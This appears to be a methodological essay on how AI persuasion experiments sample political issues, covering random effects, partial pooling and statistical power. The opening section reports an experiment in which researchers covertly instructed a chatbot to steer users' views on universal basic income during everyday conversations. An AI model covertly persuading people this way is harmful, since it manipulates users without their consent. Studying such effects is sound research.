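Velez and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot could change people's views during everyday use, without anyone having asked to discuss politics. They therefore needed an issue the chatbot could bring up naturally, which is an unusual requirement.

Researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, they instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view on universal basic income whenever an opportunity arose in conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

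The researchers chose basic income partly for its low salience. They also chose it because AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it as a response to unemployment that AI might cause, whereas the companies have no obvious stake in abortion. Their third reason was that basic income is relevant to many ordinary conversations about jobs and money. On the platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems and 4.5% concerned everyday matters of money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

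Even with this issue, the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the platform. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. Arguments for basic income were easier to work into a conversation than arguments against it, so participants whose chatbot favored the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot opposed it.

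Eight weeks of this treatment moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. It moved the hypothetical vote by an estimated 1 percentage point.

If hidden persuasion barely works on an issue that suits it, it will probably work even less well on immigration, where people hold firmer views and openings are rarer. Velez and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The favorable issue may also have made the effect of the open conversation larger than it would be on most issues, so it would be a mistake to quote 0.36 as the usual effect of an AI conversation.

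Both inferences assume that basic income is a favorable issue, and the evidence for that is thin. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which all kinds of messages moved opinion on basic income, while opinion on an immigration policy clearly shifted only when the messages were matched to the reader. The number of openings also mattered less than expected. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not move further. This is probably because the sentences naming basic income totaled a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

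A side test on a second issue supports this explanation. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They gave the chatbot either a similar persuasive instruction or one to be balanced. Opinion moved 0.17 standard deviations in favor of social media. So a chatbot with a restrained instruction can persuade people when they spend a whole conversation on the subject, although the two issues may differ in other ways.

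### Issues that participants supply

When researchers assign issues from a fixed list, some participants care deeply about the issue they get and others have never thought about theirs. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez gives this as the reason for what he calls tailored experiments. He and Patrick Liu wanted to study how people defend strong convictions, and there is no single issue that everyone has strong convictions about.

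Velez and Liu asked each participant to write a sentence describing a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. The language model GPT-3 condensed the answer into a statement for the participant to rate, then wrote arguments for and against it. The answers covered 66 subjects, and no subject accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

This procedure also narrows the range of issues. Velez and Liu asked participants about issues "that define the American political system", which steers people towards national politics and away from, say, a local school closure. They excluded the 17% of participants for whom GPT-3 returned no usable text. This would have left a milder set of issues if the model had failed mostly on sensitive topics, but they found no clear difference in failure rates between topics.

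In their second experiment, participants were also asked to choose a less important issue, one they followed but had no strong opinion about, from a list of ten that included foreign aid and the minimum wage. The comparison is useful because each person supplies both a strong and a weak opinion. Counterarguments had some effect on the weak opinions and no detectable effect on the strength of the strong ones, though most of those were already at the top of the scale.

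When participants supply the issues, the average effect is no longer the typical effect as defined earlier. It becomes

share naming issue 1 × effect among those people + share naming issue 2 × effect among those people + …

Suppose 80% of participants name abortion and move by 1 point, while 20% name farm subsidies and move by 6. The average effect across participants is 2 points, although the average across the two issues would be 3.5. Each effect also applies only to people who care about that issue. The 6 points on farm subsidies come from people who named it, perhaps farmers, and the rest of the public might respond very differently. The design measures how far people move on the issue that matters most to them, but it can't be used to compare one issue with another.

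*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used participants' own issues for another reason. Critics had complained that the standard questionnaires in conspiracy theory research don't cover the full range of theories people believe. So the researchers asked participants to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated how strongly they believed it. The model then argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed something else.

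In the first study, 72% of the 1,055 people who answered the opening questions went on to the main experiment. Another 21% named no theory or described something the model did not classify as a conspiracy theory. The researchers also removed the 3.5% whose belief was below the midpoint of the scale and the 3.6% whose theory the model had summarized wrongly. Everyone who remained could lower their belief by at least 50 points, so the result describes believers rather than the general public.

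How the researchers asked may also have mattered. Participants in the first study had already rated 15 well-known theories, which could have brought some of those theories to mind. In the second study, the researchers replaced that list with a definition of a conspiracy theory. The share of participants who qualified fell to 65%, and the effect of the conversation fell from 16.8 to 12.3 points. Chance could explain much of that difference, and the researchers also changed other details.

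The first study also allows a rare check on wording, because 303 participants named a theory that closely resembled one of the 15 on the standard list. Measured with the standard wording, the change was 12.0 points. The comparison with 16.8 points is only suggestive, because these participants had chosen famous theories, but the effect clearly did not depend on having the AI write the statement.

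Costello and colleagues published a correction in September 2026 that reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The overall result, a fall in belief of about 20%, did not change. Few AI persuasion experiments cover so many claims outside ordinary policy debates. Xu and colleagues' study of AI search summaries, for example, used only four health issues.

### Whether a population of issues exists

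One objection to everything said so far about sampling is that nobody can say how many issues a country has, whereas it has a definite number of residents. Raising the minimum wage to $15 and raising it to $16 could count as one issue or two. If the invented team split food irradiation into separate issues for meat, fruit and spices, each with an effect of 14 points, its list would grow from three issues to five and its typical effect would rise from 8 to 10.4 points, even though no opinion had changed.

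The problem is smaller in research on consumer choice, such as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), because a researcher could treat a shop's catalogue as the population and draw products from it at random. There is no similar catalogue of policy questions or conspiracy theories.

Researchers can construct a population of issues and publish the method they used. The list of questions that YouGov asked in a given year is arbitrary, but anyone can inspect it, and a critic who thinks it leaves out local politics can add local questions and see whether the result changes. Publishing the method also makes a better kind of replication possible. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new but comparable stimuli, just as it uses new but comparable people. Another team could apply the same filters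 to newer topics on YouGov's website and test those. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused old stances, so their experiment can't show whether the original results depended on that particular list.

Some statisticians think researchers can treat stimuli as random without having drawn them at random from all possible ones, as long as they could have chosen others (*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, 2019). This is a reasonable way to acknowledge that a different list of issues would have given a different answer, but it doesn't correct a biased list. If people change their views more on Anthropic's 28 issues than on most, treating those issues as random draws will widen the interval around the average, but the average will still be too high.

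*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn et al., 2025) argues that researchers should choose stimuli for internal validity, meaning confidence that the result has the cause they say it has, and should not try to represent a larger population of stimuli. This is good advice for an experiment that compares two prompts. A varied list in which each issue appears with both prompts and both sides rules out many rival explanations, whether or not it represents politics as a whole. The advice does not help someone who wants to know how far AI moves opinion on political issues in general, because that question also covers issues the researchers did not choose.

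Another answer to the objection is to give issues different weights. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which is about using language models in place of human participants, describes the target as the population from which a researcher imagines drawing scenarios, and allows some scenarios to be likelier than others. With a weight w_j for each issue, the average becomes

(w_1 × δ_1 + w_2 × δ_2 + … + w_J × δ_J) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_J).

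Suppose people discuss the minimum wage 12 times as often as food irradiation, and hospital waiting times 7 times as often as food irradiation. The weighted average of the invented effects is (1 × 14 + 12 × 8 + 7 × 2) / 20 = 6.2 points, compared with 8 when all three issues count equally. Weighting also reduces the problem of splitting one issue into several. If the three kinds of food irradiation share the single issue's weight, the weighted average stays at 6.2.

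Weights are hard to choose because measures of attention disagree. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, economic problems came up 45 times as often as abortion. But when participants in Velez and Liu's experiments were asked what issues they cared about, abortion was among the most common answers. Weighting issues by how often they come up in chatbot conversations would therefore nearly remove abortion from the average, while weighting them by people's stated concerns would make it one of the most heavily weighted issues. Weighting by stakes, such as how much public money a policy would cost or how close a vote is likely to be, requires even more judgment. Giving a few issues heavy weights also means that an error on any one of them distorts the result more.

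Researchers can avoid the problem by limiting their claims to the kinds of issues they studied. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, state that their results apply to issues on which AI persuasion occurs. Clifford and Rainey urge care in generalizing from one issue but argue that single-issue experiments have important advantages. Velez and colleagues could hardly have run eight weeks of carefully piloted hidden persuasion on hundreds of issues.

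Such limits help only if they appear alongside the number. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain in the main text how they selected their issues, but their abstract reports the 12.6-point shift on "one of 60 policy issues" without mentioning that they picked those issues for large effects. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily take 12.6 points as the figure for policy issues in general.

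## Treating issues as random effects

Published estimates of AI persuasion usually come with a margin of error, but most of these margins don't account for how the estimate might change with a different set of issues. Readers may therefore mistake the margin for the range across policy issues in general.

Statisticians can account for the possibility that other issues would have given different results by treating issues as random effects, as they already treat participants. This makes little difference in a study with hundreds of issues but a large difference in a study with two. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about when it is appropriate.

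### From words to issues

The argument for treating issues as random effects began with experiments on words. Suppose a researcher shows 30 people 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they recognize the nouns faster. A standard analysis tests whether another 30 people would show the same difference on the same 40 words. But the researcher wants to make a claim about nouns and verbs in general, and 40 other words might give a different result.

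*The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (2012), a blog post, explains that standard analyses in psychology treat participants as random draws from a population but stimuli as fixed, so their conclusions apply only to the stimuli tested. Coleman objected to treating stimuli as fixed in 1964, and Herbert Clark made the objection famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

Clark's remedy combined two tests. One, F1, uses each person's average over the words, and the other, F2, uses each word's average over the people. Each F is the squared difference between nouns and verbs divided by its squared standard error. The combined test is

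min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2).

If F1 is 9 and F2 is 6, min F′ is 54/15, or 3.6. The threshold for significance in an experiment of this size is about 4, so the difference is significant in each separate test but not in the combined one. The formula in effect adds the squared error from sampling people to the squared error from sampling words.

*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) simulated experiments to see how often these tests would find a difference that didn't exist. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 each did so at least ten times as often as they should have. When words varied little, the combined test was too cautious and would have missed real differences.

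*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found the same neglect in that field. Researchers who measure implicit attitudes, for example, show participants photographs of particular Black and White people to represent whole groups, but seldom account for the sampling of photographs. The paper attributes this partly to the awkwardness of older methods and proposes mixed models, which handle people and stimuli in one analysis. Katie Wolsiefer, who works on the same kind of attitude tests, points out that when researchers ignore stimulus variation, their results generalize to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli.

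### A model with terms for issues

A mixed model for a persuasion experiment describes one person's agreement after the conversation, y, on issue j as

y = α + a_j + (δ̄ + ψ_j) × T + error.

The part in brackets applies only to the treatment group, where T is 1 instead of 0. The error is the difference between one person's answer and the average for their issue and group, and its standard deviation is σ_y. The table gives the other terms for the three invented issues, calculated as if the group averages were exact.

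| Term | Meaning | Food irradiation | Minimum wage | Hospital waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Average agreement without persuasion, over all issues | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| a_j | How far agreement on this issue departs from α | −15 | −11 | +26 |
| δ̄ | Typical effect | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| ψ_j | How far the effect on this issue departs from the typical effect | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Sum | Average in the treatment group | 65 | 63 | 94 |

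The random intercept is a_j and the random slope is ψ_j. A study can include a random intercept without a random slope, and the difference is easy to miss in print. In the statistical software R, `(1 | issue)` specifies only a random intercept, while `(1 + T | issue)` specifies both.

A random intercept for each issue absorbs differences in average agreement between issues. These differences don't bias the estimated effect, because every issue appears in both groups and a_j cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's. But they add noise if the model ignores them. With 1,000 people per issue and a σ_y of 25 points, the standard error of the average effect is about 1.1 points without the intercepts and 0.9 with them, so including them narrows the confidence interval.

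The uncertainty about the typical effect reflects variation in the effect across issues only if the model includes the random slope. Without it, ψ_j stays in the error term and is treated as if each participant had been given a different issue. The model then adds roughly σ_ψ²/N to the squared standard error, where N is the number of participants, when it should add σ_ψ²/J, where J is the number of issues. With 3,000 participants, three issues and a σ_ψ of 6 points, it adds 0.01 instead of 12.

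The two models give very different intervals for the invented chatbot's average effect of 8 points. With random intercepts only, the interval runs from about 6 to 10, which is correct for these three issues. If the issues are treated as a sample from a larger population, the standard error comes from the spread of the three effects (14, 8 and 2). Their standard deviation is 6, so the standard error of their average is 6/√3, or 3.5 points. A standard deviation based on three numbers is so unreliable that a 95% interval needs 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from −7 to 23. This is the correct interval for the average effect in that population, and its width shows how little can be learned about the population from three issues.

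### What one issue shows about the typical effect

With a single issue, nobody can estimate the spread from the data, but it's possible to work out what happens for a given spread. The experiment's estimate is

estimate = δ̄ + ψ_j + chance error from assigning people to groups.

Each group has N/2 people, so the squared standard error of each group's average is σ_y² / (N/2), or 2σ_y²/N. Subtracting one average from the other adds these together, which gives 4σ_y²/N. Its square root is the usual standard error, 2σ_y/√N. If the researcher picked the issue at random, ψ_j is a second, independent source of error with variance σ_ψ². The standard error for the typical effect is then

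√(4σ_y²/N + σ_ψ²).

Clifford and Rainey apply this formula using estimates from an experiment on party cues with a seven-point scale, where σ_y is 1.87 and σ_ψ is 0.18. A similar experiment by Ben Tappin gave almost the same values, 1.8 and 0.18. With 1,000 participants, the usual standard error is 0.118, but the standard error for the typical effect is 0.215, so the usual confidence interval is only 55% as wide as it should be.

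Such a "95%" interval reaches 1.96 × 0.118 = 0.232 either side of the estimate. Estimates differ from the typical effect with a standard deviation of 0.215, so the interval covers 1.08 standard deviations on each side. If the errors are normally distributed, it contains the typical effect 72% of the time. If the typical effect were zero, a researcher using this interval would wrongly claim a positive effect 14% of the time, compared with the intended 2.5%.

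| Participants | Usual standard error | Standard error for the typical effect | Width of the usual interval, relative to the width needed | Intervals that contain the typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.374 | 0.415 | 90% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 55% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 0.068 | 0.193 | 35% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.184 | 20% | 31% |

Coverage falls as the sample grows because the interval narrows around the effect for one issue, which usually differs from the typical effect. The third column shows that adding participants still reduces the estimate's error, but never below 0.18, so the interval increasingly overstates the estimate's precision.

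Anything else that makes the estimate for one issue more precise also makes its interval less likely to contain the typical effect across issues. This includes the common practice of adjusting for each person's first rating. In the disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, final ratings had a standard deviation of 27 points on the 0–100 scale, which fell to 19 points after adjusting for the first rating and the issue. If the spread between issues were 2.3 points, as in the study of 24 models' written messages, the interval from a one-issue experiment with 1,000 people would contain the typical effect 76% of the time without the adjustment and 64% with it. The adjustment is still worth making because it reduces the total error.

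These figures apply when the researcher picks the issue at random. Many researchers pick an issue on which they expect a large effect, as Velez and colleagues did with basic income. If the true effect on the chosen issue is one standard deviation above average, Clifford and Rainey calculate that 67% of intervals contain the typical effect with 1,000 participants, and only 25% with 3,000. Almost all the intervals that miss it are too high. Widening the intervals is the wrong fix because they would still be centered too high.

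### What the AI studies fitted

Four large AI persuasion studies used three kinds of model for their main results.

| Study | Issues | Main model | Does the interval allow for variation in the effect between issues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707-issue study | 10, then 697 | Ordinary regression with robust standard errors | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petition experiments | 8 in each experiment | Mixed model with a random intercept for issue | No |
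| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 60 | Mixed model with a random intercept for issue | No, but an extra analysis estimates the effect by issue |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | 2, with two sides each | Random-effects meta-analysis | Yes, across four combinations of issue and side |

The 707-issue study used robust standard errors, which remain valid when some groups' answers vary more than others'. But these treat participants as independent, even though everyone assigned to the same issue shares the same ψ_j. If ψ_j had a standard deviation of 3 points across issues, the choice of issues would add an error with a standard deviation of 3/√697, or 0.1 points, in the main part of the study, and 3/√10, or 0.9 points, in the part with ten issues. An error of 0.1 points is negligible beside an average effect of 9.4 points, but 0.9 points would matter to anyone who generalized from the ten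 issues to British politics as a whole.

The choice of issues has less effect on comparisons between prompts or chatbots that argue on the same issues. For example, the uncertainty about the information prompt's 2.29-point gain depends on how much that gain varies by issue, not on how much persuasion itself varies.

The published formula for the second petition experiment ends in `(1 | issue)`, a random intercept for each issue. Eight petitions are few enough that the choice of petitions could affect the result. If the true effect on signing had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across petitions, this choice alone would contribute a standard error of 5/√8, or 1.8 points. The main result, a 19.7-point rise in signing, is much larger than that, but differences of a few points between sets of petitions would be unsurprising.

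The researchers also repeated their analysis eight times, leaving out one issue each time, and found that one result depended on a single issue. In the first experiment, persuaded participants made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that raised money for the organization behind the petition. Without the child poverty petition, that effect was no longer statistically significant. This check is useful, but it doesn't widen the published interval. Researchers could use the eight estimates to calculate a standard error that accounts for the choice of issues, a method called the jackknife.

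Everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment talked to a persuasive chatbot, so a random slope would describe how much the effect of disclosing the chatbot's instructions varies by issue. The random intercepts capture differences between issues in persuasion itself, and had a standard deviation of 2.6 points after adjustment for the first rating. With 60 issues, adding a random slope would change little. Even if the effect of disclosure had a standard deviation of 5 points across issues, the margin of error around the 6.8-point reduction would grow only from ±2.4 to about ±2.7.

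### A meta-analysis of four effects

Chen and colleagues originally planned to use a fixed-effect average, which assumes that all the estimates reflect one true effect and gives the most precise estimates the most weight. They switched to a random-effects meta-analysis, which lets the true effect differ between the four combinations of issue and side.

The switch made the intervals much wider. Claude Sonnet 4.5's four effects were 7, 16, 20 and 31 percentage points. The planned method, applied to the published estimates, gives an average of 17.8 points with an interval from 16 to 20. The random-effects average is 18.7, with an interval from 9 to 29. The wider interval is much more believable, because the planned one excludes the effects of 7 and 31 points by a wide margin, even though their standard errors are only 2.3 points.

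Even 9 to 29 is probably too narrow. That interval uses a multiplier of 1.96 standard errors, which suits a large number of estimates. With only four, the multiplier should be about 3.2, and the interval would run from 2.5 to 35. The four combinations are also not independent draws from a population of issues, because they come from only two issues.

The pooled intervals are also a poor guide to which model is more persuasive. Grok 4 averaged 11.8 points, with an interval from 6 to 18 that overlaps heavily with Claude's. But both models argued in the same four combinations, so they should be compared within each one. Claude led by 12.3, 2.2, 6.8 and 6.0 points, an average of 6.8 with a standard error of 2.1. Treating the two pooled averages as unrelated would give a standard error of 5.9. Even with the larger multiplier needed for four differences, the interval for Claude's average lead runs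 from just above zero to 13 points. The evidence that Claude is more persuasive than Grok is therefore stronger than the overlapping intervals suggest, though it still comes from two issues.

### Partial pooling

A model with random slopes also estimates the effect for each issue, using partial pooling. This takes a weighted average of the issue's own estimate, which is noisy when few people discussed the issue, and the average over all issues, which ignores real differences between them. The issue's own estimate, with standard error s, gets a weight of σ_ψ² / (σ_ψ² + s²), and the average over issues gets the rest. The same correction applies to issues chosen for their large earlier effects. The next table uses invented numbers, with a typical effect of 8 points and a spread of 3.

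| Issue | Participants | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight on own estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food irradiation | 1,000 | 14 | 1.6 | 78% | 12.7 |
| Bus lanes | 100 | 14 | 5.0 | 26% | 9.6 |
| Zoo licensing | 100 | −2 | 5.0 | 26% | 5.4 |

Food irradiation and bus lanes have the same estimate, but the model gives much more weight to the first because it comes from ten times as many people. On zoo licensing, the chatbot seems to have pushed people away from its position, but a modest positive effect is more likely given how noisy that estimate is and how the chatbot did on other issues. The pooled estimate has a margin of about ±5 points, so an effect close to zero is still possible.

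Partial pooling reduces error on average over all the issues, but it understates the effects on issues that are truly exceptional. If the chatbot really did backfire on zoo licensing, the model's estimate would not show it until more people had discussed that issue. Including information about the issues, such as their salience, can help, because the model can then pull an obscure issue towards the average for obscure issues instead of the average for all of them. Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, recommend reporting the spread and the effects on particular issues, and perhaps how those effects vary with characteristics such as salience. Their hierarchical model, which does this kind of pooling, performed well on data from a very large study of ways to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes.

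Shrinkage also affects how to read a list of pooled estimates. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that, after partial pooling, disclosing the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on each of the 60 issues. The estimates agree partly because pooling pulls each one towards the average. Each issue had only about eight people in each group, so a separate estimate for one issue would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. Even if disclosure truly reduced persuasion by 6.8 points on every issue, about 14 of the 60 separate estimates would point the wrong way by chance. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that no issue was a clear exception, but weak evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion on every one of them.

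### Why a few issues reveal little about the spread

Random slopes, partial pooling and the wider intervals all depend on σ_ψ, which is hard to estimate from a few issues. Adding participants can't make up for having few issues. Even if researchers knew the true effect on each issue exactly, they would have only one number per issue from which to estimate σ_ψ. The next table shows the 95% interval for σ_ψ in that ideal case, when the observed standard deviation is 3 points and effects follow a normal distribution.

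| Issues | 95% interval for the spread, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 to 96 |
| 3 | 1.6 to 19 |
| 8 | 2.0 to 6.1 |
| 30 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| 60 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

Real experiments do worse, because noise in each issue's estimate adds to the observed differences between issues, and the model has to subtract it. With few issues, the estimated spread after subtraction is often zero. If the true spread is 3 points and each issue's estimate has a standard error of 4, a simple calculation of this kind would put the spread at zero 47% of the time with three issues and 28% of the time with eight. When the estimate is zero, a model with random slopes gives the same narrow interval as one without them, and a reader sees no sign of the error.

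Chen and colleagues averaged Claude's effects over the two sides of each issue. On college tuition, the effects on the two sides clearly differed, at 31 and 7 percentage points. The estimated spread between sides was 17 points, so the interval for the average effect was wide, from −4.5 to 43 points. On the minimum wage, the effects were 20 and 16 points, a difference smaller than its standard error. The estimated spread was zero, so the interval was much narrower, from 14 to 19.5 points. But the minimum wage data are compatible with a true gap of 10 points as well as with no spread.

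Researchers with few issues can take the spread of effects across issues from a larger study, as in the calculation for a single issue, and show how the interval changes under several plausible spreads. A Bayesian model does this more formally by starting with a range of plausible spreads and updating it with the experiment's data. Both approaches rely heavily on information from outside the experiment, but ignoring variation between issues assumes a spread of exactly zero, which is usually a worse assumption.

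### The case for treating issues as fixed

*The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out that treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error. If a campaign cares about only one ballot measure, including the spread across issues would make the interval needlessly wide. Clifford and Rainey concede that their criticism of one-issue experiments is somewhat unfair, because those experiments are meant to measure the effect on that issue.

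The choice of issues creates uncertainty only if the study leaves out some issues in the population. If researchers draw J issues at random from a population of M, the spread across issues adds about (σ_ψ²/J) × (1 − J/M) to the squared standard error. This term is zero when they test all M issues. The ordinary regression therefore needs no correction for the choice of issues if someone cares only about the 697 stances in Hackenburg and colleagues' longer list.

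Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) make a different argument for fixed effects in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. They accepted that Clark had changed how psychologists analyze experiments, but thought many psychologists had misunderstood the problem. They argued that the ordinary test across participants is enough if researchers carefully match the words in each condition, or rotate them so that every word appears in every condition. Critics reply that matching prevents an unfair comparison but doesn't show whether the result holds for other words.

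In the mixed model, matching and rotation control for a_j, the differences between issues in average level, but not for ψ_j, the differences in effect. An AI persuasion experiment controls for a_j automatically if every issue has a treatment group and a control group. Raaijmakers and colleagues' advice therefore works well for persuasion experiments if the effect is about the same on every issue, or if the claim covers only the issues tested. It fails for a claim about the typical effect when effects vary across issues.

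Some researchers raise a more basic objection: the issues were not drawn at random, and a random slope can't correct for a list chosen for large effects. Treating hand-picked issues as fixed is more candid, provided that the conclusion is limited to those issues. Researchers often analyze issues as fixed but then describe the result as the persuasiveness of AI in general.

An experiment on one issue can support a claim about the direction of effects on other issues if we assume that most effects have the same sign. Clifford and Rainey consider this assumption reasonable for many research questions, and it seems reasonable for chatbots that argue openly for a position. A clear positive effect on one issue would then suggest that AI can persuade people on many others, but it would not show by how much.

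For studies with two or three issues, it is usually best to report each issue's effect with its own interval and leave out the average. Studies with dozens of issues can report two intervals for the average, one for the issues tested and one for the population of issues they represent. Readers interested only in the tested issues can use the first, and those interested in political issues in general can use the second, as long as the researchers say how they chose the issues.

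## How many issues an experiment needs

When researchers study a randomly chosen issue, their estimate of the typical effect carries an error with a standard deviation of σ_ψ, however many people take part. Adding issues shrinks this error, because an issue on which people move unusually far can offset one on which they barely move. If researchers spread N participants evenly over J issues, the standard error for the typical effect is

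√(4σ_y²/N + σ_ψ²/J).

The first term is the error from assigning people to groups. It depends only on the total number of participants, because although each issue's estimate gets noisier as its share of participants falls, averaging over J issues exactly offsets the added noise. The second term is the error from the choice of issues, and only using more issues can reduce it.

The next table uses the party-cue values that Clifford and Rainey applied to a single issue, a σ_y of 1.87 and a σ_ψ of 0.18 on a seven-point scale. The last column shows the margin of error when researchers have to estimate the spread from the same data.

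| Issues | Standard error, 10,000 participants | Standard error, 1,000 participants | 95% margin, 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.215 | Impossible to estimate |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.174 | ±2.2 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.131 | ±0.30 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.121 | ±0.24 |

A thousand people on two issues give a slightly more precise estimate of the typical effect (standard error 0.174) than ten thousand people on one (0.184). With one issue, the standard error never falls below 0.18, however many people take part. But two issues are still too few, because two estimates barely show how much effects vary between issues. A 95% interval therefore has to extend 12.7 standard errors on each side, or ±2.2, which is too wide to be useful on a seven-point scale.

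With 1,000 participants, most of the gain in precision comes from the first ten issues. Going from ten to fifty issues cuts the standard error by only 8%. With 10,000 participants, the same increase cuts it by about a third, so a longer list helps more in a larger experiment.

Rainey and Clifford recommend about 25 to 50 issues and 20% to 50% more respondents than a one-issue study would have. The formula gives similar numbers. A one-issue study with 3,000 people would have a standard error of 0.068. To estimate the typical effect with the same precision, a team would need about 3,500 people with 50 issues, 4,200 with 25 or 9,800 with ten. With six issues or fewer, it could not reach that precision however many people it recruited.

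These figures depend heavily on the spread of effects across issues. Rainey and Clifford tried their model on four artificial sets of effects, each with a true typical effect of 0.36. The 90% interval ran from 0.33 to 0.42 when the effect was the same on every issue, and from 0.04 to 0.57 when the effects took only two values, with a spread of 0.72.

The formula assumes that researchers draw the issues at random from the population and include a control group for each one. If a team instead used 25 issues for the treatment group and 25 others for the control group, differences in average agreement between issues would no longer cancel. If that average varied as much as it does across the three invented issues (a standard deviation of about 18 points on the 0–100 scale), the choice of issues alone would give the estimated effect a standard error of about 5 points.

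### Why more participants can't replace issues

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that exists. Researchers usually raise it by recruiting more people. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, show that when everyone responds to the same few stimuli, recruiting more people raises power only up to a maximum, which may be low.

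The reason is visible in the formula. As N grows, the first term disappears and the standard error settles at σ_ψ/√J. Suppose a short message moves opinion by 2 points on the typical issue, and its effects have a standard deviation of 2 points across issues. If the effects follow a normal distribution, these are the highest levels of power that any number of participants can achieve:

| Issues | Maximum power |
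|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 99% |

The limit applies only to claims about the typical effect. With enough people, a team would almost certainly detect the effect on each of its two issues.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that adding participants may not give an experiment adequate power, although many researchers expect it to. In their example, the effect is medium-sized (half a standard deviation) and each stimulus is used in only one of two conditions, as when two chatbots argue on separate lists of issues. If differences between stimuli make up 30% of all the variation in responses, their formula gives a maximum power of about 19% with eight stimuli and 70% with 32, however many people take part.

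Power also rises if the stimuli are more alike, but Judd and colleagues point out that the results then apply only to similarly restricted stimuli. A team that tested 20 questions about hospital funding might find that effects vary little between questions and get a precise average, but that average would apply only to questions about hospital funding.

### Comparing two models on the same issues

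When researchers compare two AI models, they care about one model's lead over the other. If both models argue on every issue, the standard error of the average lead is

√(4σ_y²/N + σ_lead²/J),

where N counts the people who talk to either model and σ_lead is the standard deviation of the lead across issues. The spread of persuasion itself drops out, since an issue on which people move easily helps both models.

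If the two models have the same spread σ_ψ, and r is the correlation between their effects across issues, then

σ_lead = σ_ψ × √(2 × (1 − r)).

If two models' effects have a correlation of 0.9 across issues, one model's lead over the other varies less than half as much as the effects do. Comparing the models then takes a fifth as many issues as measuring one model's typical effect, for the same error from the choice of issues. With a correlation of 0.5, the comparison takes just as many issues, and below 0.5 it takes more.

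The invented chatbots show both extremes. Chatbots A and B each had a spread of 3 points, but A led by 3 points on both issues, so its lead had no spread. The statistics and story chatbots had spreads of 3 points and 1 point, while the lead went from +5 to −3, a spread of 4 points.

In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average effect of the four models differed by almost 7 percentage points between college tuition and the minimum wage, but Claude's lead over Grok was similar on both issues (3.6 and 3.2 points). The similar leads suggest a high correlation, but each has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so the true leads could easily differ by several points. In the second experiment, Claude's lead ranged from 2.2 to 12.3 points across the four combinations of issue and side.

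A study that compares models can therefore often use fewer issues than one that measures persuasion in general, but this isn't guaranteed. One model's lead over another is usually smaller than the persuasive effects themselves, so even modest variation in that lead across issues can keep statistical power low.

### What extra issues cost

With 1,000 people and 50 issues, each issue gets 20 people, ten in each group. The standard error for each issue is then 0.84 on the seven-point scale, more than four times the spread researchers would like to detect. Partial pooling would give each issue's own estimate a weight of only 4%, so all 50 pooled estimates would be close to the average. The experiment would measure the typical effect well but show almost nothing about which issues are exceptional. Reducing the standard error for each issue to 0.18 would require about 430 people per issue, or more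 than 21,000 in total.

Researchers also have to word each stance, check that it is clear and confirm that the chatbot will argue for it. Mistakes are easier to miss in a long list, particularly if researchers report only the average. Simonsohn describes a 2022 study that used 20 pairs of scenarios to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if the person did it intentionally. On average they did, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that participants wanted to get him help, which is not the motive the study was testing.

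Simonsohn concludes that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough in many situations, if researchers look at the result for each. This is convincing for experiments that test why an effect occurs, since a faulty stance is easier to spot with ten issues and 100 people per issue than with 50 issues and 20 people per issue. But ten is a small number of issues for estimating the typical effect of AI persuasion.

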